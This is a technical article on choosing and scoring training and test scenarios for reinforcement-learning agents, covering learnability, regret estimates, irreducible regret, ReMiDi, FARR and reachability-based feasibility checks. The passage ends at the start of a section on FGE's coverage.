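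This matters less in training than in testing. In JaxNav, SFL tries the current policy on 5,000 new random maps after every 50 updates and trains on the 100 with the highest learnability. If a kind of map is too hard at first, similar maps can be selected later, once the robot sometimes crosses them. A finished robot no longer learns. If it always hits the wall at a certain kind of corner, its success rate there stays at 0, and a tester who looks for high learnability will miss its most consistent flaw.

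Other experiments suggest that much of SFL's benefit comes from leaving out maps that the robot always or never crosses. Giving all other maps the same score still beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, though by less than SFL did. A score that approximated regret but was zero for maps that the robot never crossed did about as well as learnability in JaxNav, but worse in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world in which the rules and goals change from task to task. The extra trial runs added little training time because the simulator runs thousands of maps in parallel. Training took about 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with PLR or ACCEL.

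### Testing on the worst solvable maps

Researchers usually test such agents on a few hand-designed mazes, but good results on those are weak evidence of how an agent performs in its worst case. Rutherford and colleagues instead sampled 10,000 random solvable maps and ran each robot ten times on every map. For each robot, they then picked the α% of maps on which it did worst, ran it on those maps again, and reported its average success rate from the second set of runs. This measure is a form of *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, a term from finance for the average of the worst outcomes.

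Without the restriction to solvable maps, the measure would not reliably distinguish good robots from bad ones. If 5% of the maps were impossible, every robot would have a success rate of zero on its worst 5%.

The second set of runs is needed because some levels land in the worst group through bad luck. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, give an example with 2,000 levels and four attempts per level, where the robot has a 50% chance of passing on each attempt. By chance, about 6% of the levels show no passes and 25% show one. The apparent worst quarter is drawn from these levels, so its measured success rate is 19% instead of 50%. Gilewicz and colleagues remove the bias by ranking levels on one set of runs and scoring them on another, then swapping the two sets.

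The training methods in JaxNav scored about the same over all 10,000 maps, but the SFL robots were clearly ahead on the worst maps. Similarly, in grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the mazes designed by people, but SFL was significantly better on the worst random ones.

A map counts as "solvable" here if a path to the goal exists, even if a robot with limited sensors and a limited turning rate could not follow it in the time allowed. In the version with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues checked each robot's path separately, so two robots that have to pass each other in a narrow corridor could each have a path and still block each other. Some maps in the test may therefore be impossible.

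For walking robots, even a path check is not available. Gilewicz and colleagues trained five simulated four-legged robots on slopes, stairs, trenches and blocks. They chose the terrain ranges so that random terrain would not be mostly unsolvable for one of the robots. The best training method got that robot across 43.5% of the hardest terrain. Three of the other robots never exceeded 5% on the same kind of terrain. The terrain may be impossible for them, or no method may have trained them well enough. Gilewicz and colleagues based their main comparison on terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, where scores were high enough to compare methods on most of the robots.

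### Newer estimates

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes an estimate based on disappointments, called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze, reaches a spot from which it expects 0.9, and then fails. If its predictions are accurate and the maze involves no chance, some policy could have earned at least 0.9, so the regret at the start is at least 0.6. In general,

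regret ≥ maxₜ [reward collected before step t + γᵗV(sₜ)] − V(s₀)

with the collected reward discounted in the usual way. The full estimate averages a smoothed version of this over the run. Its weakness is overconfidence: if the agent wrongly expects 0.9 in front of a door that leads nowhere, an impossible maze gets a high score. This is why MNA needs the rule that a level no attempt has ever solved scores zero.

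The paper tested the estimates in three environments: ordinary mazes, mazes in which the agent must fetch a key to unlock a door, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The table shows the average success rates on levels designed by people.

| Training method | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
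| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |

MNA was the best of the three estimates in both kinds of maze, by the widest margin where the agent needed the key. Few random mazes require a key, and those that do are hard, so an estimate that favors easy levels misses them. In Sokoban, most random levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. MNA and MaxMC both score these levels zero, but ACCEL did much better with MaxMC. The paper's explanation is that many solvable Sokoban levels are already difficult, so favoring easier ones helps. Filtering out impossible levels was not enough by itself, since SFL also does this and reached only 2%.

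*PACE* (2026) drops regret and measures how much the agent learns from a level. After a trial run, it computes a provisional training update and scores the level by

S = (1/α) ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

where θ_old and θ_new are the policy network's parameters before and after the update and α is the step size (θ here does not stand for a scenario). For a small step in the direction of steepest improvement, the gain in return is approximately equal to S. On a standard set of mazes, agents trained with PACE scored 96.4% on a measure that averages the middle half of the results, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier method. But the derivation assumes idealized updates, and the score has the same blind spot as learnability. If every attempt fails and the agent expected to fail, it has little to learn from, whether or not the level is solvable.

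Chance can also distort these scores. If a level's outcome depends on a coin toss, every policy passes half the time, so the true regret is zero, but learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) point out this problem in their own system in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*. A language model writes levels for a survival game, and learnability helps decide which ones to build on. They suggest also measuring how fast the success rate is changing, which would be zero for the coin toss. Agents also sometimes ignored a level's goal and collected easier rewards, which made the level look too hard. The researchers added a large bonus for reaching the goal, so that a low success rate would be better evidence of difficulty.

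Better ways of scoring levels may matter less than these comparisons suggest. Gilewicz and colleagues compared fourteen training schemes on their walking robots and included a control that draws random terrain at a tenth of full difficulty without scoring it. On one robot, the Unitree Go1, this control crossed 61.6% of the quarter-difficulty terrain, compared with 45.9% for robust PLR, 45.1% for robust PLR with learnability as its score, and 53.7% for ACCEL. Flatter terrain is easier to cross, so starting with easy terrain avoids many impossible levels without estimating regret. On unfamiliar types of terrain, however, the control crossed 38.6%, compared with 45.1% for ACCEL. No scheme was among the best on every robot and every test.

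### Instructions that do not fit the maze

Impossible scenarios become much more common when a program generates the task as well as the maze. For example, an agent can't follow an instruction to open a red door in a maze without doors. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) combined random instructions with random grid worlds, and only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Agents trained on these random pairs learned to solve almost none. With robust PLR or ACCEL, the solvable share of the buffer rose to nearly 100% during training, and the agents did far better.

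The filtering worked better here than in JaxNav, where SFL's selection contained considerably more solvable maps than PLR's buffer. The rewards may explain the difference. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues gave a reward only for completing the whole instruction, so the best return in an impossible pair is always zero. JaxNav also gives rewards and penalties along the way. If a robot's best run on an impossible map scored −1 and the robot expected −3, MaxMC would be 2.

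Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then changed the generator so that instructions could mention only objects present in the maze, which raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%. Agents trained on random pairs now solved about 92% of the test problems, as many as agents trained with robust PLR or ACCEL, which had improved by only one to three points. Nearly all of the regret-based methods' advantage had therefore come from removing impossible pairs, which a simple rule in the generator did almost as well.

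The rule misses some impossible mazes. For example, a maze may contain the right key in a place the agent cannot reach, and detecting this can be as hard as solving the problem. In other problems, the agent can make success impossible. In one test, the agent must face a square other than the one behind a locked blue door, because unlocking that door makes the problem unsolvable. An agent that unlocks it has still failed a solvable scenario, because another policy could have left the door shut.

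## Hidden information and regret that cannot be reduced

A regret-based adversary can gain by hiding the goal, though not by walling it in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studies a T-shaped maze in which an agent at a junction goes left or right. The goal is in one arm, but the agent cannot see which, and the run ends after one move. Always going left solves the maze with the goal on the left, and always going right solves the other, so both mazes count as solvable. But no policy solves both, because they look identical when the agent has to choose.

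Suppose the correct arm earns 1 and the wrong arm 0, and let q be the probability that the agent goes left. Its regret is 1 − q in the left-hand maze and q in the right-hand one. The larger of the two is smallest when q is ½, and both are then 0.5. If the two mazes are equally likely, the average regret is

½(1 − q) + ½q = 0.5

whatever q is. No amount of training can lower this figure, which is why researchers call it *irreducible regret*.

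### Solvable in hindsight

Each T-maze is *solvable in hindsight*, meaning that someone who knew the answer could write a policy that passes. A scenario is *solvable with the information given* if a single policy can pass both it and every other scenario that looks the same until the decisive action. A failure is evidence of a flaw only if the scenario was solvable with the information given.

Irreducible regret remains even when the reference policy has the same sensors as the tested one, because the best policy for each level is one that acts as if it is in that level. The always-left policy, for example, sees no more than any other policy but still gets the maximum score in the left-hand maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows this in an appendix that measures regret only against policies with the agent's own view.

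The practical estimates from earlier sections have the same weakness. PAIRED uses the best of several attempts by the antagonist, and an antagonist that guesses at random four times has a 94% chance of finding the goal at least once. With MaxMC, one lucky run sets the agent's best return to 1, and the score then stays at 0.5 if the agent correctly expects to win half the time. Learnability is also highest for an agent that wins half the time.

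Whether chance counts as hidden information depends on how the tester describes the scenario. Regret is zero in a level decided by a coin toss only if the scenario's description leaves out the result. If the description includes it, the best policy for that scenario is the one that happens to guess right, and the irreducible regret is 0.5. Testers often record the random seed as part of a scenario to make tests repeatable, but doing so can make bad luck look like regret.

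Hidden information doesn't always cause a loss, however. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, compare the best result possible with full knowledge and the best possible from the observations alone. For two actions, the gap is

D = ½(E|δ| − |E δ|)

where δ is the cost of the first action minus the cost of the second, and E is the average over all states that fit the observations. In the T-maze, δ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so D = ½(1 − 0) = 0.5. If a clue made the left arm 90% likely, D would be ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.1. D is zero whenever one action is at least as good as the other in every state that fits.

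Suppose a parked van may or may not be hiding a child. A car that slows down passes the test in both cases, if the test allows a short delay. The car cannot detect whether the child is there, but a crash would still be its fault.

Some losses from missing information are also repairable. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates the regret caused by how an agent interprets its images from the regret caused by what it then decides. Better training of the vision system could reduce the first kind when the image contains the answer, but the image in the T-maze does not.

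### Why learning stalls

Beukman and colleagues' T-maze gives a reward of +1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. A policy that picks an arm by coin toss averages 0, while the best return is 1, so its regret is 1. They imagine an adversary that can choose between these T-mazes and ordinary mazes where the best return is at most 0.9. Regret in an ordinary maze cannot exceed 0.9, even for an agent that always fails, so the adversary gets more regret from the T-mazes.

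If the agent favors the left arm, the adversary puts the goal on the right, and vice versa. They reach an equilibrium when the agent picks either arm with equal probability and the adversary uses each T-maze half the time. From then on, the agent practices a task it cannot get better at and rarely or never sees an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. With rewards of 1 and 0, stagnation would begin later, because an exact regret-maximizing adversary would keep choosing ordinary mazes until the regret in all of them had fallen to 0.5.

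The resulting policy satisfies the minimax regret rule, but so does every other policy that tosses a coin in the T-mazes, whether it solves all the ordinary mazes or none. The rule only limits the largest regret, so chance and the network's starting state determine which of these policies training produces. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a bound on how much worse a minimax regret policy can do in use than the best available policy. The bound is the irreducible regret in the adversary's worst mix of levels minus the irreducible regret in the levels the policy actually meets. If the policy meets only ordinary mazes that a single policy can solve, the bound is 1 − 0 = 1. The most it could lose in those mazes is 0.9, so the bound guarantees nothing.

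### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to keep the agent's behavior in the T-mazes fixed and then play the regret game again on the remaining levels. Let π₁ and Λ₁ be a policy and an adversary at equilibrium in the ordinary game, and let Θ′ be the set of levels that Λ₁ uses. The *refined game* has two rules:

- The new policy must act exactly as π₁ does after any sequence of observations and actions that could occur when π₁ runs in a level from Θ′. It may do anything after other sequences.
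- The adversary must choose levels outside Θ′, and its reward is again the regret.

Solving this game gives a new policy π₂ and a new adversary Λ₂. The levels that Λ₂ uses join Θ′, and the process repeats. A policy is *Bayesian level-perfect* (BLP) when this process has covered every level. In the example, the agent must keep choosing at random in the T-mazes, but it can learn to solve ordinary mazes because they look different.

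Each round leaves the regret in Θ′ unchanged. It also cannot raise the largest regret on the other levels, because the old policy is still a permitted choice. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy. The word "Bayesian" refers to the further result that, in every situation it can reach, the policy acts as if it held some belief about which level it is in and updated that belief by Bayes' rule.

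Applying minimax regret afresh at every point in a run fails, as a betting example shows. There are two levels, A and B, and a signal that identifies the level correctly 99% of the time. The agent then bets $100 on the level. An agent that follows the signal wins $98 on average, so its regret is $2 in both levels. But if the agent recalculates after seeing the signal, the rule treats both levels as possible without weighting them by the signal's accuracy. The agent then tosses a coin, which earns nothing on average and has a regret of $100. BLP avoids this by changing behavior only in situations that the earlier levels could not have produced.

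The drawback is that an early decision can restrict the agent's later choices. If an ordinary maze starts with the same view as a T-maze, the agent has to choose at random there too, even if that gives a worse result.

### The ReMiDi algorithm and its results

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, turns this definition into a training method. The full algorithm trains a separate policy for each round until it reaches equilibrium. The version that Beukman and colleagues tested takes some shortcuts:

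1. Run robust PLR, the method that replays stored high-regret levels, for a fixed number of rounds (1,000 in the mazes).
2. Freeze that buffer of levels and start an empty one.
3. For each new random level, run the agent's actions in the frozen levels as well. Reject the new level if everything the agent sees and does matches a run in a frozen level.
4. Train on the levels that remain, but update the policy only on the parts of a run that differ from the frozen levels.
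5. Freeze this buffer too and repeat, up to a fixed number of buffers (four in the mazes and two in the other large experiments).

A single network represents all the policies and never trains on the frozen levels again, so nothing prevents it from forgetting them.

The researchers mainly compared ReMiDi with robust PLR, using exact regret wherever they could compute it. In one experiment, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, and in another, half of the mazes blindfolded the agent by setting its whole view to zero. Robust PLR soon trained almost entirely on the T-mazes or the blindfolded mazes. ReMiDi solved more of the ordinary test mazes in both experiments. The blindfolded mazes reduced performance less than the T-mazes did, and agents trained with robust PLR still solved many of the test mazes.

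In a third experiment, the agent had to pull the right one of 64 levers. When it could see which lever was right, it received +1 for pulling that lever and −1 for pulling any other. When it couldn't, the rewards were +10 and −10. Guessing among hidden levers returns −9.7 on average, so the irreducible regret is 19.7. An agent that always pulls the wrong lever when shown the right one has a regret of only 2, so a regret-based adversary will ignore that case. Agents trained with ReMiDi and robust PLR both found the hidden lever about one time in 64, as expected from guessing. When the answer was visible, the ReMiDi agent was always right, but the robust PLR agent failed because it had almost never practiced that case.

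The last experiment used four simulated walking robots. Some levels distorted the robot's movements. Others required it to guess an arbitrary action, for a reward of +10,000 or −10,000. The table shows each method's average return in ordinary walking after training. One method is a version of PLR that stores the levels with the lowest returns, so it acts as a failure-maximizing adversary.

| Training method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
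|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR (regret) | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Failure-maximizing PLR | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Regret had no advantage over failure here, since a guessing task with large penalties attracts both kinds of adversary.

These experiments show that the stall can happen but give little evidence of how often it does, because Beukman and colleagues designed all of them to contain irreducible regret. They note that such regret had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In many of those, one policy could do well everywhere. They think rough estimates of regret have partly hidden the problem, and expect it to matter more as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires information about which observations the earlier levels could have produced. The researchers could work this out exactly in their simulators, but doing so elsewhere might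 require a learned model.

### An option that nobody chooses

Irreducible regret arises when every policy is measured against policies that suit only one scenario. A related and much older objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change how the existing ones rank, even if nobody would choose the new option. Suppose options A and B have these returns in two states, and option C is then added.

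| Option | Return in state 1 | Return in state 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 8 | – | 6 |

Without C, the best returns are 6 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. A's maximum regret is 2 and B's is 3, so A wins. Adding C raises the best return in state 2 to 8, which increases A's regret there from 2 to 6 and B's from 0 to 4. B now wins, although A's and B's returns are the same as before and C is not chosen. If B and C were the only options, C would win, with a maximum regret of 3 against B's 4. So B loses to A and to C in pairwise comparisons but wins when all three are available.

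The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, quotes Chernoff's view that the presence of an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a requirement known as the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that a rule that violates this requirement has no fixed ranking of the options. The order of systems ranked by largest regret can therefore change whenever someone adds another system.

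The dependence also makes manipulation possible. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that adding a suitable decoy can make any option win if it is the sole best option in some state. The decoy does extremely well in that state and badly in the others, as C does for B. They write about public planning, where firms propose the projects. Britain's National Grid, for example, has used minimax regret to decide each year which network projects to start.

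One of their suggestions is to measure each option against the median option in each state, because a single extreme entry has less influence on the median. However, a flaw shared by most of the systems being tested would then no longer show up as regret. They also prove that, with three or more options, any regret-based rule of the usual kind that satisfies the independence requirement amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. A main reason for using minimax regret was to avoid needing such probabilities.

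Defenders of the rule reply that C is not irrelevant, because it shows that a return of 8 was possible in state 2. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) gives axioms for minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary explain that one of them is a weaker form of independence, under which adding an option that is never better than all the existing ones cannot change the choice, unless the new option is itself chosen. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom, so a *dominated* option, one that another option matches or beats in every state, cannot serve as a decoy, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes. Manski argues that breaking an axiom matters only if it leads to worse results, and that a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated. B is not dominated, since it beats A in state 2 and C in state 1.

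The example also assumes that the chooser must pick a single option. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when randomizing is allowed and neither of two options is best in every state, the minimax-regret choice is always to randomize between them. Here, tossing a coin between A and C gives an average return of 3 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. The largest regret is 3, lower than B's 4, so C is used half the time. But a company that has to approve one braking system cannot randomize between systems each time a car brakes.

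A and B might be two robot controllers, and C a reference policy that nobody intends to use. Adding C to the references reverses the ranking of A and B, so testers should fix the set of references before they see the results. Whether C belongs in the set depends on how it gets its 8. If the robot's sensors can distinguish the two states, a single policy could get 6 in the first and 8 in the second, and C's score shows a real weakness in A. If they can't, C may get its 8 only by always assuming state 2, like the policy that always goes right in the T-maze. In that case, the fair reference is the best single policy across both states, not the best score in each.

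## Robots under forces no controller can withstand

In PAIRED's hopper experiment, a failure-maximizing adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, but nobody established whether a better controller could have withstood the forces. Two later methods were designed to determine whether a scenario can be handled, instead of maximizing regret. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) trained a separate agent on every scenario to see what return was achievable, and penalized the adversary for scenarios where even that agent fell short. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, So, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept a permanent record of every scenario in which their robot had stayed safe.

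### A penalty for the adversary

Lanier and colleagues call their method FARR, after the first words of the paper's title. The developer first chooses a threshold λ, the lowest return that counts as good enough. A scenario is *λ-feasible* if some policy can average at least λ in it, so it is a solvable scenario with λ as the pass mark. The adversary then tries to minimize a modified return:

U^λ(π, θ) = C, if U\*(θ) < λ

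U^λ(π, θ) = U(π, θ), if U\*(θ) ≥ λ

C is a constant larger than any return the policy could get. Since the adversary selects for low values, an impossible scenario is now its worst choice.

In a small game that shows the effect, an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets. The left one is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. A robot that cannot see where the bowl is decides whether to try to fetch it, and is penalized if it tries and fails. When the adversary can use the locked cabinet without penalty, the robot never tries in any equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues then set λ to 1 and C to 500, which gives the adversary a penalty of 500 for using the locked cabinet. The adversary now puts the bowl in the middle cabinet, and the robot always tries to fetch it. This is the right behavior if people will always leave the bowl where the robot can reach it.

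The same reasoning applies whenever at least one scenario is feasible. A feasible scenario gives the adversary a better result than any infeasible one, whatever the policy does, so an adversary at equilibrium never uses the infeasible ones. Lanier and colleagues conclude that an equilibrium of the penalized game is also an equilibrium of the ordinary worst-case game played over the feasible scenarios alone. This approach doesn't require a list of feasible scenarios beforehand, but it does require an estimate of U\*(θ) for each scenario the adversary proposes.

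Among feasible scenarios, FARR's adversary looks for low returns, whether or not the robot could have done better. Suppose λ is 200, and a robot gets 210 in a scenario where the best possible return is 220, and 300 in one where the best is 900. FARR's adversary picks the first scenario, where the robot has almost nothing left to learn. A regret-based adversary picks the second. A developer who must guarantee a minimum level of performance may prefer FARR's choice, while a tester looking for flaws learns more from the scenario with high regret. The two adversaries rank feasible scenarios the same way if a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and the best policy always passes those scenarios, because regret then equals the failure rate.

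### Why the agent jumps into the lava

Lanier and colleagues first trained agents in Lava World, a 5-by-5 grid in which lava surrounds a small platform. The adversary can put the goal in any cell except the starting one, and the agent cannot see where the goal is. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step that does not reach the goal, and the run ends after 20 steps. Stepping into the lava gives a reward of −15 and ends the run, even if the goal is there. The threshold λ is −10, so goals in the lava are impossible and goals on the platform are feasible.

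When the goal is in the lava, the agent fails either way, but it gets −15 for jumping in immediately and −20 for staying on the platform to search. A failure-maximizing adversary always puts the goal in the lava, so the agent learns to jump, and it will still jump when the goal is a few steps away on the platform.

The example also shows how an impossible scenario can produce regret. Suppose the agent starts beside the lava and the adversary can choose between only two goals. An agent that knew where the platform goal was could reach it with a return of −2, but one that has to search gets −5.

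| Policy | Return, goal on platform | Return, goal in lava | Regret, goal on platform | Regret, goal in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | −15 | −15 | 13 | 0 |
| Search until time runs out | −5 | −20 | 3 | 5 |

The worst-case rule picks jumping, because −15 is better than −20. Minimax regret picks searching, whose largest regret is 5. However, that regret comes from the impossible scenario, where the agent could not have succeeded but would have lost less by jumping. A regret-based adversary facing this agent would therefore put the goal in the lava.

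If the agent can randomize, the minimax-regret policy is to jump 2 times in 15. This lowers the largest regret from 5 to 4⅓ by reducing the agent's loss on the task it cannot do, but it also lowers the average return for the platform goal, which the agent can achieve, from −5 to −6⅓.

Dennis and colleagues' theorem about passing every solvable scenario does not apply here, because it requires a wide gap between passing and failing returns. In Lava World, a passing return can be as low as −10, and an agent that reaches the goal one step too late gets −11.

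The trained agents' behavior largely matched this arithmetic. Minimax training produced an agent that jumped straight into the lava. So did domain randomization, because most possible goals are in the lava. The regret-based adversary used mostly platform goals but also some lava goals, and the agent trained against it fell short of the best worst-case return on the platform. FARR, with C set to 50, came closest to that return.

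FARR counts a scenario as feasible if it is solvable in hindsight. The agent that estimates U\*(θ) trains with the goal in one fixed place, so it can learn to walk straight there, whereas the agent FARR is training has to search. FARR would also accept both of Beukman and colleagues' T-mazes, although no single policy can solve both.

### Three robots and the cost of the evaluators

Lanier and colleagues also tested FARR on three simulated robots: a running cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. At each step, the simulator pushed the robot's torso with a random horizontal force between −100 and 100. The adversary set two numbers, α and β, each between 0 and 10, which determined how the forces were distributed. The average force is

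100 × (α − β)/(α + β)

With α at 10 and β at 1, the robot faces an average push of about 82 in one direction. With both at 10, the pushes come equally from both sides and most are much weaker. Some settings made it virtually impossible for a robot to earn any reward.

To find which settings were feasible, Lanier and colleagues chose 121 combinations of α and β and trained seven controllers on each, or 847 for each robot. They used the average final return of the seven as a proxy for U\*(θ). They then compared the training methods by their worst average return over the feasible combinations, using three thresholds for each robot.

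FARR did well at all the thresholds, while minimax training failed at all of them because its adversary always settled on forces that were infeasible even at the lowest threshold. Regret and domain randomization both did well for the hopper at its highest threshold, and regret also did well for the cheetah at its highest. These were the easiest tests, because a high threshold leaves only the milder forces in the feasible set. In every other case, robots trained with either method were vulnerable to some feasible pattern of forces.

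This comparison favors FARR because FARR, unlike regret training, is designed to maximize the worst return over the feasible scenarios. The results are still useful to a developer who needs a minimum return, because they show that low regret often doesn't provide one.

Lanier and colleagues wanted to compare the objectives themselves, without the unstable training that had troubled PAIRED. For FARR, minimax and regret, they therefore used an algorithm called *policy space response oracles* (PSRO), which works in rounds:

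1. Run every stored policy in every stored scenario and put the results in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game, which gives a mix of policies and a mix of scenarios.
3. Train a new policy against that mix of scenarios and store it.
4. Store three new random scenarios, and train an *evaluator* on each one to estimate the best achievable return.

When all the agents were instead trained side by side in Lava World, as in PAIRED, neither FARR nor regret settled down. The agents kept switching between nearly fixed search routes, and the adversary kept moving the goal in response.

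Most of the computation goes to training the evaluators. They use the same training procedure as the robot, so three out of every four training runs serve only to find out what was achievable. For the cheetah, each run lasted 7 million steps, or 21 million steps of evaluator training per round. A robot experiment took about 72 hours on a computer with 128 logical processor cores. Another limitation is that the adversary does not learn. It can only choose among randomly generated scenarios, which may be enough when a scenario consists of two numbers but could easily miss a rare, difficult case in a larger space.

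The developer also has to choose λ. Lanier and colleagues recommend setting it to the lowest average return that an ideal agent would get under the conditions it will meet in use. Setting λ too low lets impossible scenarios back in. At λ = −20, for example, every goal in Lava World would count as feasible, because an agent can get −20 by standing still. Setting it too high excludes scenarios the robot should handle. When the right value is unknown, Lanier and colleagues suggest that tuning this one number may be easier than setting separate limits on everything a complex adversary can change.

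An evaluator that fails to learn a solvable scenario can also make it look impossible. A hard scenario may be learnable only by an agent that has practiced on easier ones, as So and colleagues point out. For example, walkers that trained from scratch on POET's obstacle courses failed, so FARR would have classified the courses as impossible and penalized the adversary for using them.

### States that a controller can keep safe

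Control engineers can sometimes calculate which scenarios are solvable without training anything. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis* does this for a system whose equations of motion are known. Let h(s) measure the danger in state s, with positive values for failures such as a collision, and define

V(s) = min over π of max over k of h(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state after k steps from s. V(s) is the greatest danger that the system will ever meet from s onwards under the best possible controller. If V(s) is zero or less, some controller can avoid failure forever, and s belongs to the *safe set*. If V(s) is positive, failure is inevitable. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the result depends on the limits of the robot's motors and on what disturbances the engineer assumes. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes the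 calculation as a game between the controller and a disturbance that pushes the system towards failure, much like the robot and its adversary.

Standard software calculates V on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten values per variable, six variables require a million grid points, and the 14 variables of So and colleagues' hopper would require 100 trillion. According to *Learning Maximal Safe Sets Using Hypernetworks for MPC-based Local Trajectory Planning* (2024), existing tools usually cannot handle more than six variables. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but *Beyond Terminal Constraints* notes that the learned sets come without formal guarantees. A network's output therefore does not prove that a failure was unavoidable.

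So and colleagues illustrate the problem with adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit the car in front. A scenario consists of two numbers: the strongest acceleration or braking a that the weather allows, and the speed v at which the car is closing on the one ahead. If the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the gap is d and the brakes act at once, the car can avoid a crash when

v² < 2ad

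With a gap of 40 metres and dry-road braking of 8 m/s², the car can avoid a collision at closing speeds up to about 25 m/s. On ice, with braking of 1 m/s², the limit is about 9 m/s.

An adversary that can choose both numbers will combine ice with a high closing speed. Every controller then crashes, and all crashes get the same score, so the worst-case rule treats all controllers as equally good. The agent learns nothing from these impossible scenarios, whereas in Lava World it learned a bad habit from them.

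So and colleagues instead look for the largest set of scenarios in which a policy can stay safe, and for a policy that stays safe in all of them. Their definition lets the policy depend on the scenario's parameters, as if the car knew how slippery the road was. A real car may not be able to measure the grip in advance, so it could crash in one of these scenarios because it lacked that information.

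### What one safe run proves

So and colleagues' method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), relies on the fact that a pass proves a scenario solvable, while a failure proves nothing. If the dynamics are deterministic, so that the same actions in the same scenario always have the same result, one safe run is enough proof because it can be repeated.

This proof also stays valid as training continues. If a later version of the policy crashes in a scenario that an earlier version survived, the later version has a real flaw. With a return of 0 for staying safe and −1 for failing, the regret is exactly 1, and no separate reference policy is needed.

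Each round of FGE has five steps:

1. Choose scenarios for practice. By default, 88% come from those that a classifier currently marks as infeasible, 10% from a rehearsal list and 2% from the original distribution.
2. Run the policy in these scenarios and update it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Add every scenario with a safe run to the permanent record.
4. Retrain the classifier on a mix of recorded scenarios, all with the label "safe", and the latest runs, with labels that match their outcomes.
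5. Find a recorded scenario in which the current policy is likely to fail, using a second network's predictions, and add it to the rehearsal list.

The last step uses a failure-maximizing adversary that can choose only scenarios with a recorded pass. The first step spends most of the practice on scenarios that may be impossible, which is the opposite of selecting them by regret or learnability. FGE wastes some training this way, but it also keeps the robot practicing on solvable scenarios it has never passed, which selection by learnability leaves out.

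The classifier's ideal output for a scenario θ is

q(θ) = [m D(θ) + (1 − m) p(θ) ρ(θ)] / [m D(θ) + (1 − m) ρ(θ)]

Here m is the share of the training mix that comes from the record, by default one half. D(θ) and ρ(θ) are the frequencies of scenario θ in the record and in the latest runs, and p(θ) is the current policy's success rate on it. The classifier marks a scenario as feasible if q is at least 0.5. The table covers the case where m is one half and a recorded scenario is equally common in both sources.

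| Scenario | Safe run on record | p | q | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | No | 0 | 0 | Infeasible |
| Solvable, never yet passed | No | 0 | 0 | Infeasible |
| Passed once, now always failed | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | Feasible |
| Always passed | Yes | 1 | 1 | Feasible |

The record keeps the third-row scenario from looking impossible after the policy has forgotten how to pass it, but this protection is limited. If that scenario were three times as common in the latest runs as in the record, q would fall to 0.25 and the label would be wrong. Increasing m makes such errors less likely.

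So and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier never marks an impossible scenario as feasible. An impossible scenario cannot produce a safe run, so neither source ever labels it "safe", and q is zero. The proof requires deterministic dynamics, an error-free record, and a network that fits its training objective perfectly. A real network may not meet the last condition. It tends to give similar outputs for similar scenarios, so it could mark an impossible scenario as feasible if many similar scenarios are safe. The rehearsal list avoids this error by drawing on the record instead of the classifier's labels.

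The record also depends on how long the runs last. So and colleagues define safety as avoiding failure forever, but most of their tasks stopped after 1,000 steps, so a robot that would have fallen later still counts as safe.

### How much FGE covered

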